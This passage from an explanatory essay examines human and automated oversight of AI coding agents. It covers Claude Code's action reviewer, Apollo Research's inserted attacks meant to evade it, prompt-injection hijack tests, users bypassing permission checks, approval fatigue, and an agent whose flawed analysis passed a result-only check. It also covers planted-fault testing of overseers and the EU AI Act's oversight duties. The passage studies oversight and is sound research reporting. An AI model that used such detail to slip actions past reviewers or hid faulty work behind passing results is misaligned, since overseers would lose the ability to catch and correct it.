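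Under the checking rule, a more accurate expectation helps only when it changes a decision. Suppose the developer believes the agent succeeds 95% of the time and then learns that the true figure is 85%. If her checks find 60% of failures, she starts checking its patches and saves about 6 minutes per task. If they find only 15%, checking isn't worth the time at either success rate, so she still loses an average of 30 minutes per task. This is a reason to measure how many faults people catch and how long checking takes, as well as how accurate their expectations become.

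### Letting another program check

A company can also move part of the checking to software. Claude Code's automated reviewer checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

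The reviewer blocked far more of the planted commands than the paid testers refused. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested it by inserting attacks designed to get past it into records of real coding work. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic cautions that this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through text it read succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. Only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded with all permission checks off, so that test is mainly evidence about the models rather than the reviewer.

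This reviewer looks for dangerous actions, not wrong code. It is unlikely to block a patch that fails to subtract refunds, so a developer who stops approving commands still has to decide whether to read the patch. Blocking harmless actions also wastes time. At one company, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted the reviewer submit about 25% more code changes, but these users chose to adopt it, and the figure counts all changes, including incorrect ones.

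People can save their attention for the actions that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight each kind of sensitive action needs, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The actions with the greatest impact would generally need a person's approval. However, actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent permitted to read a customer list and send email could leak the list by emailing it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

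### Can people still step in?

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every step as long as they can intervene when it matters. One of its reasons is that users often skip approval already. It reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An automated reviewer gives these users a check they would otherwise not have.

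Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people tire of approving requests, but doubt that those people will remain able to intervene. Agents produce more text and actions than people can follow, so people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Like Bainbridge's operators, they also get out of practice because they do less of the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that if companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, training may reward work that is easy to approve rather than work that is right.

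The paper bases its argument on earlier research, and some steps are better supported than others. Approval fatigue and lapses in monitoring are well documented, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence that AI use erodes skills comes largely from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from users' own accounts, so it doesn't establish that developers catch fewer faults after a year of using agents.

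Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people rarely study these closely, and that no interface can help someone who has been approving requests for too long. A further objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences relies on the same approvals whose quality is in doubt.

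They want companies to schedule breaks, have people regularly work without AI, and make sure overseers don't benefit from approving the work. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. This would give the developer a separate estimate of $d$, which her own records can't provide. If her employer plants 20 faulty patches and she catches 8, $d$ is about 0.4. If she then finds faults in 8% of the agent's real patches, its true failure rate is about 20%. With only 20 planted faults, the rate could be from about 13% to 42%, and the estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. Planted errors also take time to review, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

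In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh treat failure as a normal part of working with agents. An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. A better agent fails less often, but its failures are harder to notice. They argue that a person can intervene in time only if she understands the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it.

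The main example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer was within the accepted margin, so it would have passed a check of the result alone. But the agent had used a single fly to represent the group instead of averaging across all the flies, and the answer was close only because that fly happened to be typical.

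Finding such a fault means looking at the process, which can take more time than the task justifies. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words or about half an hour's reading, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. They recommend showing people a few cues that reveal likely failures instead of the whole record. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. The plot quickly reveals many errors, but it does not reveal an error that shifts every label by a single video frame.

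All three sides think constant approval works badly, but they disagree about what happens to people when the agent rarely asks for their approval. Testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests fewer requests might keep people alert. Bainbridge's account of operators and the research on rare targets suggest fewer requests might leave them less prepared. A company could test this by following two groups of developers for several months, with one group asked to approve every command and the other only those the reviewer refers to them. It could then plant the same dangerous command for both groups. It should also plant faults in code, since loss of skill probably matters more for finding a fault that requires understanding the program than for catching a command that deletes a database.

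### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A coding agent that fixes a login bug would not normally be one of them. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duty, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong.

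Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Staying aware of automation bias may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that they could describe times when they had overseen it less carefully, but didn't necessarily notice while it was happening. A training course that explains the bias may therefore do little for an overseer on her sixtieth approval of the day. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether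 anyone can do it at each decision. Article 14 sets no minimum share of failures that overseers must catch, so a company could give an overseer every power on the list without finding out whether she catches any failures.
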